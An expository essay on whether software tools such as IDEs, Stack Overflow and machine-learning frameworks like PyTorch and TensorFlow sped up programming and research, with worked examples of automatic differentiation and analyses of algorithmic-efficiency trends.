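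The experiment gives little evidence of how much time an IDE saves, because every student had one. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of types. Eclipse's completion was weaker for Groovy because it rarely inferred a value's type, and Petersen and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain the difference. Types and completion are hard to separate in practice, because completion can suggest useful operations only if it can determine what the object is, and declared types are the easiest way to do that.

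Other controlled experiments found narrower benefits. In a review of their own series, Petersen and colleagues reported that static types reduced the time to fix type errors but made no measurable difference for logic errors. Their first experiment had favoured a dynamically typed language on a small task and found no significant difference on a larger one. In another group's experiment, programmers using Code Bubbles, an environment that displays related pieces of code side by side, finished tasks sooner and more correctly than programmers using Eclipse. A qualitative study of Visual Studio, Microsoft's IDE, at one company found more mixed results, because libraries and components had become more complex as the tools improved.

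Companies later built more ambitious completion tools by training neural networks on code. In *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022), Google engineers Maxim Tabachnyk and Stoyan Nikolov reported that more than 10,000 of the company's developers had used a system that combined a language model with the older kind of completion based on rules and types. Over three months, developers who received single-line suggestions took 6% less time between one build or test and the next than a control group. The comparison was large enough to detect a small effect, but Google was reporting on its own tool, and the measure leaves out work done before and after coding. Trials of AI coding assistants that began around the same time tested systems that could write much longer passages.

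### Tools and the cost of whole projects

For projects that take years, cost models provide a rough estimate of what tools save. COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm and others at the University of Southern California developed, predicts how many person-months a software project will take. In its manual, the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) gives a formula that can be written as:

effort = 2.94 × size^E × (product of 17 multipliers)

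Size is in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E depends on factors such as how familiar the project is and how well the team works together. It usually exceeds 1, because larger teams spend more time communicating and larger programs take more work to fit together. Each multiplier adjusts for one feature of the project, and a value of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

COCOMO II multiplies its estimate of a project's effort by 1.17 if the team has only basic tools to edit, code and debug, and by 0.78 if it has mature tools that cover the whole life of the software and fit well with the team's methods. If a project would take 400 person-months with ordinary tools, the model predicts 468 with the weakest and 312 with the strongest, a ratio of 1.5. By Amdahl's law, tools that reduce a project's total effort by a factor of 1.5 must affect at least a third of the work. The ratio is well below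 the factor of 2½ that General Motors found when it gave up assembly language. However, COCOMO II takes the number of lines of code as given, so it does not count the benefit of a tool or language that lets people write fewer lines.

In this model, the people on a project matter more than its tools. The predicted effort is twice as high for a team of analysts at the 15th percentile of ability as for one at the 90th. For programmers, the ratio is about 1.8. These ratios are much smaller than 28 to 1, partly because they describe teams, in which individual differences average out.

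The manual also gives some idea of how much tools improved over time. Tools rated ordinary in the 1981 version of the model, which drew on projects from the 1970s, are rated very weak in COCOMO II. Moving from very weak to ordinary tools cuts predicted effort by about 15%. If the model is right, improvements in typical tools over roughly two decades reduced the work on a program of the same size by that much.

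These estimates come from fitting the model to records of past projects, where tools were not assigned at random. A company that buys good tools may also have better managers, and statistical adjustment is unlikely to remove all such differences. The tool rating was also crude. Several cost models of the period based it only on how many activities the tools covered, and ignored how mature the tools were, how well they worked together and whether users had support.

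In the late 1980s and 1990s, makers of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools hoped for larger savings by helping with the design work that Brooks considered essential. The tools let a team draw diagrams of a system's data and procedures, check them for consistency and generate some of the code from them. Many organisations bought the tools but hardly used them. Chris Kemerer reported in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (1992) that, a year after introduction, 70% of the tools were never used. Jones noted in *Analyzing the Tools of Software Engineering* that software workers use tools for two to seven hours a day, yet the literature contains very little quantitative analysis of how tools affect productivity.

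None of these experiments or models measured research output. At best, they show how much a team could save in producing a program it had already decided to write.

### Searching for how to do something

A programmer who doesn't know how to connect to a database gains little from a fast compiler. Before the web, programmers usually consulted a manual or book, or asked a colleague. By the 2000s, they were searching the web for examples as they worked and copying or adapting what they found.

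In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), Joel Brandt, Philip Guo and colleagues measured how much time programmers spent on the web. Twenty people built a web chat room in a laboratory and spent an average of 19% of their programming time online. Some visits were long because the participant was working through a tutorial on an unfamiliar technique. Many lasted less than a minute, often because the participant already understood an idea and only wanted to check the exact syntax.

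By Amdahl's law, the participants would have worked at most 1.23 times faster if search had taken no time. But this calculation counts all time on the web as lost, and some of it replaced slower work. Copying 20 lines of working code in two minutes can save an hour of writing and debugging. The study had no group without web access, so it cannot show how much time the web saved. Its participants were also building something from unfamiliar parts in an afternoon, which probably requires more searching than maintaining a program they know well.

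Stack Overflow opened in 2008 as a public site where programmers ask and answer technical questions. Readers vote on the answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted. Lena Mamykina and colleagues studied its first two years in *Design Lessons from the Fastest Q&A Site in the West* (2011). More than 92% of questions received an answer, and the median time to a first answer was 11 minutes, faster than most colleagues could promise. Most visitors never had to ask, because they found through a search engine that somebody else had asked the same question.

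Quick answers from question-and-answer sites can make code less secure. In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Yasemin Acar, Michael Backes and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 54 Android developers worked on four programming tasks involving security or privacy. Each developer was assigned to use Stack Overflow, the official documentation, books or any sources they chose. Those who could use only Stack Overflow produced more working code than those with the official documentation, but their code was less secure. Participants looked at 139 Stack Overflow discussions in all, and only 17% of these contained secure code.

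This result shows why measuring task speedup alone can mislead. If the experiment had recorded only whether the code ran, Stack Overflow would have looked better than the documentation. Somebody might have had to spend time repairing the security flaws later, or the flaws might have harmed a user. Similarly, in research code, an example that runs but handles the data wrongly can do more harm than good, because the error may reach a published result.

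A public answer can still save far more time than it takes to write. Suppose a programmer spends 20 minutes answering a question, and over the following years 1,000 people each save 10 minutes by reading the answer. Together they save about 167 hours, 500 times as long as the programmer spent. The same answer given privately to a colleague would have saved only 10 minutes. Brooks used the same reasoning to argue for buying software instead of building it, since many users share the cost of development. Readers can also correct a public answer, add a newer method or point out a case in which it fails.

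Evidence on whether better search improves research is much scarcer. The closest is *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), by Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang, which treats China's 2014 block on Google's search engine and other services as a natural experiment. It compares patents by inventors in mainland China with patents by inventors in nearby places that still had access. After the block, inventors in China drew on knowledge from a narrower range of fields than the comparison group. This suggests that a good search engine helps people find ideas they would not have known to look for, which is different from finding a familiar idea sooner.

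Even if the two groups were otherwise comparable, Google provides much more than programming help, so the result cannot be attributed to sites like Stack Overflow. Patents are also only an indirect measure of research output. Drawing on a wider range of knowledge may make an invention better, but that does not show how much faster the field advances. No comparable study links Stack Overflow itself, or IDEs, to the rate of scientific discovery.

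### Fewer public questions after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could answer many programming questions in seconds, and programmers began asking fewer of them in public. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated the effect in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

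The decline extended to experienced users as well as beginners, and the quality of posts, as measured by readers' votes, did not change much. If ChatGPT had replaced only poor and repetitive questions, average quality should have risen.

The number of posts kept falling after the study ended. According to Stack Overflow's public database, new questions fell from roughly 100,000 in November 2022 to roughly 25,000 in December 2024. Activity on the site had been declining for some years before ChatGPT, so language models cannot be the only cause.

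A private answer from an assistant may well be better for the person asking, since it arrives at once and fits their code, but other people can't find it later. The old public answers remain, so the loss should be greatest for new tools. When a new version of a library breaks existing programs, a thousand people may each work out the same repair with an assistant, and none of them may publish it. Assistants were trained partly on public answers, so they may also have less to learn from as fewer new ones appear. They can partly make up for this by reading documentation and source code and by testing code. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted posts, so their study doesn't show whether programmers as a group now solve more problems or fewer.

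## Machine-learning frameworks: what they automated and how fast they spread, 2007 to 2022

A *machine-learning framework* is a software library that supplies the parts for building and training models, along with fast code for the chips that run them. It saves more work than a Stack Overflow answer, which spares many people from solving the same problem but which each of them still has to fit into their own program. Between 2007 and 2022, frameworks automated much of the mathematics and low-level programming that machine-learning researchers had done themselves, and almost everyone in the field came to rely on one.

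### A neural network without a framework

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called *weights*. To train it, a program runs the formula on examples, measures the error as a single number called the *loss*, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the loss smaller. To make these adjustments, the program needs the *gradient*, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes.

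Before frameworks, a researcher with an idea for a new network wrote the loss as a function of the weights and worked out on paper a formula for its derivative with respect to each group of weights. Then she wrote separate code for the network and the gradient. A mistake in the gradient code often didn't stop the program but made the network learn badly, so a bug was hard to tell from a bad idea. To catch such mistakes, researchers would change one weight a little, run the network again and check whether the loss changed by about the amount the formula gave. Anyone who altered the network had to repeat much of this work.

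Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog until the mid-1990s. Both languages suited logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks, so most neural-network researchers wrote in low-level languages such as C++. Good software for neural networks began to appear only in the 2000s.

To make a network run fast, researchers had to write yet another program, this one for a graphics processing unit, or GPU. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits the matrix multiplications that take up most of a network's running time. The programmer had to decide how to split each operation among the chip's many small processors and when to move data between its memories. Alex Krizhevsky, then a student in Toronto, wrote his own GPU code for AlexNet, the network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the boom in deep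 learning, the training of networks with many layers.

### Automatic differentiation

A computer evaluates even a long formula as a series of simple operations, and each operation has a known rule for its derivative. In *reverse-mode automatic differentiation*, the framework records the operations as it carries them out, then goes back through the record from the loss to the weights, applying each operation's rule.

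Take a model that predicts w × x + b, where w and b are the weights. Its loss is the square of the gap between the prediction and the right answer, y. Suppose w = 1, b = 1, x = 2 and y = 5.

| Operation | Value | Derivative of the loss with respect to this value |
|---|---|---|
| a = w × x | 2 | −4 |
| p = a + b | 3 | −4 |
| e = p − y | −2 | −4 |
| L = e² | 4 | 1 |

The framework fills in the values from top to bottom and the derivatives from bottom to top:

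1. The loss changes exactly as much as itself, so the last row gets 1.
2. The derivative of e² is 2e, so e gets 2 × (−2) = −4.
3. Subtracting a fixed number changes nothing about the rate, so p also gets −4.
4. Since p is the sum of a and b, both get −4. This is the gradient for b.
5. A small change in w changes a by x times as much, and x is 2. The gradient for w is therefore −4 × 2 = −8.

Raising w from 1 to 1.01 confirms the result, because the loss falls from 4 to 3.9204, a drop of 0.0796, which is close to 8 × 0.01 = 0.08. Training then moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1.4 and b becomes 1.2. The prediction rises to 4 and the loss drops to 1.

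Suppose the researcher now wants to square p before comparing it with y. By hand, she would have to derive a new formula for the gradient of w, 4x(wx + b)((wx + b)² − y). In a framework, she adds one line, q = p². The new value of q is 9, so e becomes 4 and L becomes 16. Working backwards, the framework computes a gradient of 8 for both e and q. It already has the rule for squaring, so it computes 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 for p. The gradient for b is also 48, and the gradient for w is 96, the same as the formula gives. Someone had to write a rule for each basic operation once, and those rules then cover any model that combines the operations.

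Reverse mode is also fast. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights and typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass, whereas testing a million weights by changing them one at a time would take a million extra runs. It does use more memory, because the framework has to keep intermediate values such as e until the backward pass uses them. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation, as the method is called in neural networks, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Frameworks let researchers use it without implementing it themselves.

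### Ready-made parts

The main frameworks automated different things, partly because their builders had different users in mind.

| Framework | Year | Where it began | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch | 2002 | Idiap, a Swiss research institute | Ready-made layers, later with a scripting language and GPU support |
| Theano | 2007 | University of Montreal | Automatic gradients and GPU code from a mathematical description |
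| Caffe | 2013 | University of California, Berkeley | Fast image networks that users described in a text file |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Google | Training on many machines and running finished models in products |
| PyTorch | 2016 | Facebook | Automatic differentiation of ordinary Python code as it runs |
| Transformers | 2018 | Hugging Face, a start-up | Language models and their trained weights behind one interface |
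| JAX | 2018 | Google | Functions that users can differentiate repeatedly, compile and spread over many chips |

Torch and Caffe automated less of the calculus than Theano did. Each layer came with hand-written gradient code, and the framework chained the layers together. Users could easily rearrange existing layers, but to add a new one to Caffe they still had to write its forward and backward code.

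The frameworks also relied on *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. Chip makers write many of these, and Nvidia distributes kernels for its GPUs in the cuDNN library. A researcher who asks for a convolution, the standard operation in image networks, gets code that specialists have spent years tuning. Common layers, training procedures and data loaders also became library calls. Researchers could read each other's code more easily because it used the same parts.

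*Pretrained weights* saved computing time, which a coding tool normally can't do. In 2018 Google trained the larger version of BERT, a language model, for four days on 16 of its cloud computing devices, or about 1,500 device-hours. Anyone who downloaded the weights could adapt them to a task such as question answering in about an hour on one device. Sharing weights therefore eased a computing bottleneck for projects that could start from an existing model, but it didn't help people who wanted to change how the original training worked.

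### Graphs and line-by-line execution

Theano and the first version of TensorFlow made the user define the whole calculation as a *graph* of operations before running data through it. If a researcher set a to 2 and b to 3 and wrote `c = a + b`, printing c gave a description of an addition, not 5. PyTorch ran each line immediately, so printing c gave 5. This style is called *eager execution*, and an earlier Japanese framework, Chainer, had made it popular.

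With a fixed graph, the whole calculation is available in advance, so the framework can rearrange it for speed and run the finished graph on a phone that has no Python installed. But an error in the graph may surface only when data reaches it, far from the line that caused it. Networks whose structure depends on the data are also awkward to write. To process a sentence word by word, a PyTorch user writes an ordinary loop, whereas a TensorFlow user needed a special looping operation inside the graph.

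Researchers mostly preferred eager execution. Horace He, then a student at Cornell, gave some reasons in *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (The Gradient, 2019). PyTorch behaved like the rest of Python, so a user could pause a model at any line with a standard debugger. Its interface also stayed fairly stable while Google kept changing TensorFlow's. He argued that researchers usually work with modest data sets on fewer than eight GPUs and are held back by the time it takes to implement an idea. A 10% faster run means little to them but can save a large company millions.

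The choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow resembles the one between time-sharing and batch processing, except that PyTorch, the more convenient option, was only slightly slower. Both frameworks spent most of their running time in the same chip makers' kernels, which probably explains why TensorFlow's graphs never gave it a decisive lead in speed.

The two frameworks then became more alike. PyTorch added a way to turn a model into a graph in 2018, and TensorFlow made eager execution the default in version 2.0. PyTorch's conversion was imperfect. One method, *tracing*, runs the model once and records the operations, so if the code has two branches, the graph contains only the branch that ran.

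### How researchers moved to PyTorch

Horace He measured the shift by searching the text of every paper from the major machine-learning conferences for "PyTorch" and "TensorFlow". He left out papers that mentioned both frameworks and papers with authors at Google or Facebook, which had their own frameworks to promote.

| Conference | PyTorch papers, 2018 | PyTorch papers, 2019 | TensorFlow papers, 2018 | TensorFlow papers, 2019 |
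|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (vision) | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL (language) | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
| ACL (language) | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR (general) | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML (general) | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |

Across the five conferences, PyTorch's share of these papers rose from 38% to 67% in one year. The number of PyTorch papers grew from 167 to 588, while the number of TensorFlow papers barely changed, from 278 to 285. These counts do not quite support his conclusion that researchers were abandoning TensorFlow in droves. Some authors surely switched, but much of PyTorch's increase may have come from newcomers and from people who had used other tools or had not named one. A mention is also only a rough sign of use. He had interned on PyTorch that summer, though he collected the data independently and tested how much his exclusions mattered.

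By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62% of the public paper implementations listed by the website Papers with Code, TensorFlow for 7% and JAX for 1%. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, who quote these figures, thought the JAX figure understated its growing use, since DeepMind had publicly adopted it. The site counted code rather than papers, so its shares are not strictly comparable with Horace He's, but PyTorch's lead over TensorFlow had grown from two to one to roughly nine to one.

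PyTorch thus became the majority choice about two and a half years after its public release in January 2017. FORTRAN had spread faster, but it competed with hand coding, whereas PyTorch overtook a free Google framework that already did the same job. Researchers often write new code for each paper anyway, so switching takes little extra work. Once most of their colleagues have switched, being able to reuse those colleagues' code is another reason to switch.

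### Effects on the field

Such counts record what researchers chose, not how much time they saved. In *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, Langenkamp and Yue (2022) asked how open-source software changes what the field does. They interviewed 23 people, and all the practitioners among them called open-source tools a crucial part of their work.

In Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's summary of the results, the software acts through standardization, experimentation and community. Standardization lets people who share a framework run and extend each other's models. Experimentation becomes easier because the tools save hours of debugging, and they also lead researchers to new designs. Their example is the Tree-LSTM, a network whose shape changes with the grammatical structure of each sentence. They call such designs unimaginable under fixed graphs, but "awkward" would be more accurate,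 since Google released a TensorFlow add-on in 2017 to handle them. Members of the community report faults, write tutorials and sometimes become contributors, and companies hire from among them.

In a thesis with the same title, Langenkamp (2022) also used records of contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to quantify the software's impact, and then compared its cost with its economic benefits. He concluded that the average dollar invested had created at least $100 of value worldwide, or $30 billion in that year. These figures imply an investment of at most about $300 million. A ratio of this size is plausible for software that millions of people can copy for free. But it is an average, so the next dollar may bring much less, and it covers the whole economy, of which research is a small part. The estimate also depends on what people would have used otherwise. If TensorFlow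 had never appeared, most of its users would have picked another framework rather than gone back to deriving gradients by hand.

The statistician David Donoho makes the boldest claim for sharing. In Donoho (2023), *Data Science at the Singularity*, which a journal published in 2024, he attributes the recent speed of machine learning to *frictionless reproducibility*. By this he means that a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and start modifying it. It requires three practices:

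- shared data
- shared code that others can run exactly as the original team did
- public challenges, with an agreed task, a numerical score and a leaderboard

Donoho argues that the process stops if shared data, shared code or a common task with a score is missing. In the million-dollar Netflix contest to predict film ratings, entrants had common data and a score but did not widely share their code, so others could not readily build on it. Many sciences share data and code but set no common task, so researchers have no score to beat. He counts open-source software, including PyTorch, as necessary but far from sufficient, because rerunning an experiment means rebuilding its whole computing environment. It also takes a community that cares about the result.

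Other fields have far more friction. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites an analysis of psychology papers in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced. This supports Donoho's description of the difference between fields, but not his claim about its effect on progress.

His own examples suggest other causes. He estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold over the same period, and he describes enormous investment in deep learning. He also says that the biennial contest in predicting protein structures has followed all three practices rigorously for three decades, with gradual improvement in its results. The results jumped when DeepMind entered with a great deal of computing power and new deep-learning methods. Sharing may have been necessary for that jump, since DeepMind built on public data,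 but it was evidently not enough. Whether cheaper tools and easier sharing raised research output overall is a separate empirical question.

### Ideas that fit the tools badly

A tool that speeds up one kind of research can hold back another without making it any harder. Suppose testing a new idea used to take 20 days. A framework cuts this to 2 days for ideas made of standard parts but leaves it at 20 for ideas that need a custom kernel. In the time it takes to test one unusual idea, a researcher can now test ten standard ones, so she has a good reason to drop the unusual idea even if it is promising.

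*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) argues that engineers had become excellent at speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Barham and Isard, both Google researchers, ran into this problem with *capsule networks*, an alternative to the usual image networks meant to cope better with rotated objects. The central operation of a capsule network is not an ordinary convolution, so no tuned kernel existed for it. The best solution in both TensorFlow and PyTorch was to imitate it with operations that did have kernels. This worked, but it copied and rearranged about 100 times more data than the calculation needed.

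The difficulty extends to how people write programs. An array of images might have four dimensions, for image number, height, width and colour. The frameworks identified these by position, so if a programmer mixes up height and width in square images, the program runs without reporting an error. Naming the dimensions would prevent the mistake, but Barham and Isard explain that experimenting with named dimensions was painful because the kernels required a fixed order. Kernel writers, in turn, had little reason to support a feature that no framework used.

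Hooker calls the general pattern the *hardware lottery*: an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. This held deep learning back for decades. Most of its algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the general-purpose processors of the time were badly suited to large matrix multiplications, and the GPUs that finally made it practical were developed for video games. Hardware was probably not the only obstacle, since large labelled collections of images also came late. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different machines. The same is true of capsule networks, which may have faded because the tools suited them poorly or because they were not good enough.

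Software can have the same effect as hardware. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular tool for *automated planning*, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search. FastDownward was harder to install, and outside its own forum they found no answer to most of the problems they searched for. A job site listed more than 15,000 positions that mentioned deep learning and 8 that mentioned automated planning. Better tools attract users, who create jobs and then better tools, so engineering support explains part of deep learning's lead, though outsiders can't tell how much.

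Researchers depend on chip makers, but not entirely. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a market to build for. This remedy is slow, though. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

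### Moving code between chips

In principle, a framework lets the same program run on different chips. Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) tested how far this was true in *The Grand Illusion*. For each of three frameworks, they chose about 65 functions, including the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest. They ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia GPU and on a *tensor processing unit* (TPU), Google's chip for machine learning.

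| Framework | Functions failing some or all tests on the GPU | Functions failing some or all tests on the TPU | Working functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed at least one test. The slowdown was more than tenfold for 81% of the PyTorch functions. JAX did well because Google had designed it for the compiler that TPUs use, whereas PyTorch added support for that compiler later, in a separate library.

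These figures probably overstate the trouble for an ordinary project. A function that failed one test out of several counted as a partial failure, and some tests failed only because the TPU stores numbers less precisely. The tests were also very short. Sorting a small array in PyTorch took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, but much of the TPU's time may have been overhead, such as moving data or recompiling, that a long training run would spread over many steps. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that real training differs from their tests. Still, a researcher who wanted to move PyTorch code to a TPU faced weeks of repairs if a vital function was missing. Most people could avoid this by staying with Nvidia's chips, which gave them a reason not to switch.

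### Compilers for the frameworks

One solution is to have a compiler write the missing kernels. Suppose a network doubles every number in a large array, adds 1 and squares the result. With a separate library kernel for each operation, the GPU reads the whole array from memory and writes it back three times. A compiler can *fuse* the operations into one kernel that reads and writes the array once. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, so this can make the sequence up to three times faster, and nobody has to write a kernel for that combination in advance.

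Barham and Isard found that early versions of these compilers handled only small fragments of code and often produced code that ran far below the chip's best speed. After an hour of automatic search, the code for an ordinary convolution was still eight times too slow. In another test, the compiler beat a hand-tuned kernel, but took about 17 minutes to do so. The first FORTRAN compiler took about as long to compile a whole program of a few hundred statements, whereas this was a single kernel, and a neural network may need many.

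Even so, the compilers gave people with unusual ideas a new option. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang (2018), used Facebook's compiler on the uncommon layers of a capsule network and made training 2.2 times faster in PyTorch. They believed their version was the fastest in PyTorch at the time. The gain was modest compared with the hundredfold waste of data movement, but it came from a course project rather than a team of GPU specialists.

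PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, brought this approach to ordinary users. Its compiler follows normal Python code, converts the parts it can into graphs and generates fused kernels for them. It runs the rest line by line. Researchers can therefore keep the coding style they preferred and still get much of the speed that graphs offered.

Compilers still miss improvements that require reorganising a calculation. *Attention*, the central operation in modern language models, was already heavily used in 2022, when researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, a hand-written kernel that avoids storing a very large intermediate table. It was much faster than the existing versions, but it computed only certain forms of attention, so anyone who needed a different formula lost the speedup. In 2024 PyTorch added a tool that lets users describe many such variants in a few lines of Python and compiles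 each into a similar kernel. The tool was built because so many people wanted to modify attention, and an operation with few users would still need somebody to write the kernel by hand.

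## Whether cheaper research tools sped up research: trends and natural experiments

By 2019 most machine-learning researchers had free frameworks that computed gradients and ran models on GPUs. If these frameworks sped up research as well as programming, progress might have quickened as they spread, from roughly 2015 to 2019, and researchers who used them might have progressed faster than similar researchers who did not.

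Google released TensorFlow in November 2015 "to accelerate machine learning research", as it wrote in *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year* (2016). Anyone could download it from the first day, so comparing users with non-users would run into selection effects. Comparing research before and after the release would also be unreliable, because researchers could already use similar free software such as Torch, as Wired Campus pointed out in *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research*. Someone who moved from Torch to TensorFlow gained much less than someone who had been deriving gradients by hand.

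No published study seems to isolate the effect of TensorFlow or PyTorch on research output. *PyTorch* (2019) says the effect of the framework's design on ease of use "is hard to measure", and counts mentions in other papers instead. The nearest thing to a test is Rock's *Engineering value* (2022), which used the TensorFlow release and LinkedIn records of people's jobs and skills to study what deep-learning talent was worth to firms. Firms whose employees had AI skills tended to have higher market values, but changes in those skills between 2014 and 2017 did not explain changes in a firm's revenue productivity over the same years. Investors may have been paying for gains they expected later.

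Evidence on sharing code and models bears more directly on research but is weaker. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) reports that the share of papers with public code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. The most cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, consistently came with code. Sharing code may attract citations, but strong teams may also be more likely to share it.

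*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reports that language-model researchers became significantly more active on GitHub after Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. The paper makes no strong causal claim and treats GitHub activity only as a rough sign of research. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA could also have prompted some of the activity.

### Algorithmic efficiency before and after frameworks

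Without a comparison group, the remaining test is whether progress sped up over time. Algorithmic efficiency is the best available measure for this.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet results to separate the effects of algorithms, data and computing power. Ho and colleagues (2024) did something similar for language in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues reported that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

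| Source | Task | Years | Time for the training requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 2012–2022 | 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language | 2019–2026 | 9 months, calculated from the 700-fold fall |

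The two image studies differ by almost a factor of two, although they use the same benchmark and mostly the same years. The choice of method can therefore produce a difference as large as the apparent near-doubling in speed between the first and last rows, which readers might otherwise attribute to everyone having a framework.

None of these series can show whether the slope changed around 2015 to 2017. Three of them begin in 2012, only three years before TensorFlow, and the fourth begins when PyTorch was already the majority choice. At Hernandez and Brown's average rate, the computing requirement would fall by a factor of about 5 in three years, and one or two good network designs could account for that.

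The estimates are also so uncertain that even a doubling of the rate of progress could go unnoticed. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval ranges from a 28% fall in the requirement per year to an eightfold fall. That interval is based on the whole period, and splitting the data in two to compare rates would widen it.

The dates are also imprecise, because some researchers had Theano or Torch long before TensorFlow, while others were still writing their own GPU code in 2012. A proper test would need a measure that goes back to the 1990s, before any of these frameworks existed, and would have to account for the much less powerful computers of the time.

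### How a steady trend can hide a useful tool

Even if efficiency improved at a constant rate from 2012 to 2023, frameworks might still have helped a great deal. Over the same period, laboratories bought far more computing power, investors put in more money and many more people joined the field. These changes should have sped up progress, so a constant rate suggests that something was slowing it down. The usual explanation is that people find the easier improvements first.

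Here is an invented example in which frameworks double each researcher's output, while the remaining ideas become twice as hard to find:

| Year and tools | Researchers | Results per researcher | Total results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, old tools | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2022, old tools | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 2022, frameworks | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Total output rises tenfold between 2012 and 2022, while output per researcher stays the same. Half of the results in 2022 depend on frameworks, but anyone who saw only the first and last rows would attribute the whole increase to hiring. The middle row shows what would have happened without frameworks, which nobody can observe.

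The same reasoning applies to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

yearly improvement in efficiency = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of efficiency already reached. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If, for example, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a field whose efficiency has risen 100-fold needs ten times as much research labour to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If the number of researchers has grown only fivefold, the rate will halve unless better tools make each researcher twice as productive.

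Economists have found that steady growth takes more and more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms have reached similar conclusions. The smooth trend may therefore have depended on a series of new tools, including frameworks. But it is equally consistent with frameworks having done very little, if the extra people and chips were enough to offset the growing difficulty.

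### Progress from a few large ideas

The efficiency figures also average over many small improvements and a few very large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas mattered. They started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without important innovations from those years. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from the literature that others added less than another factor of 10. Together these account for a factor of less than 100, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

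Gundlach and colleagues found that the explanation was scale. Before 2017 most language models used LSTMs, networks that read a passage one word at a time. Google researchers then introduced the transformer, which processes the whole passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. By extending this trend to the largest models, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change to transformers. Most of the other innovations they tested gave about the same benefit at every size.

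The factor of 6,930 is extrapolated from small experiments to models that take far more compute to train, so its exact size is doubtful. The qualitative result still changes how to read the efficiency series. If an idea halves the compute needed to train a small model but cuts the compute for a very large one to a twentieth, a laboratory that adopts it and then moves from small models to large ones will see its measured gain rise from 2-fold to 20-fold, even though its researchers have discovered nothing new. Growth in computing power would then have produced much of the gain attributed to better algorithms in these series.

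This mostly suggests that faster coding has limited benefits. A framework or an AI assistant can help a researcher test many small changes, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all such changes in a decade combined to a factor of less than 100. Confirming that an idea works better at large scale takes big training runs, which faster coding does little to shorten.

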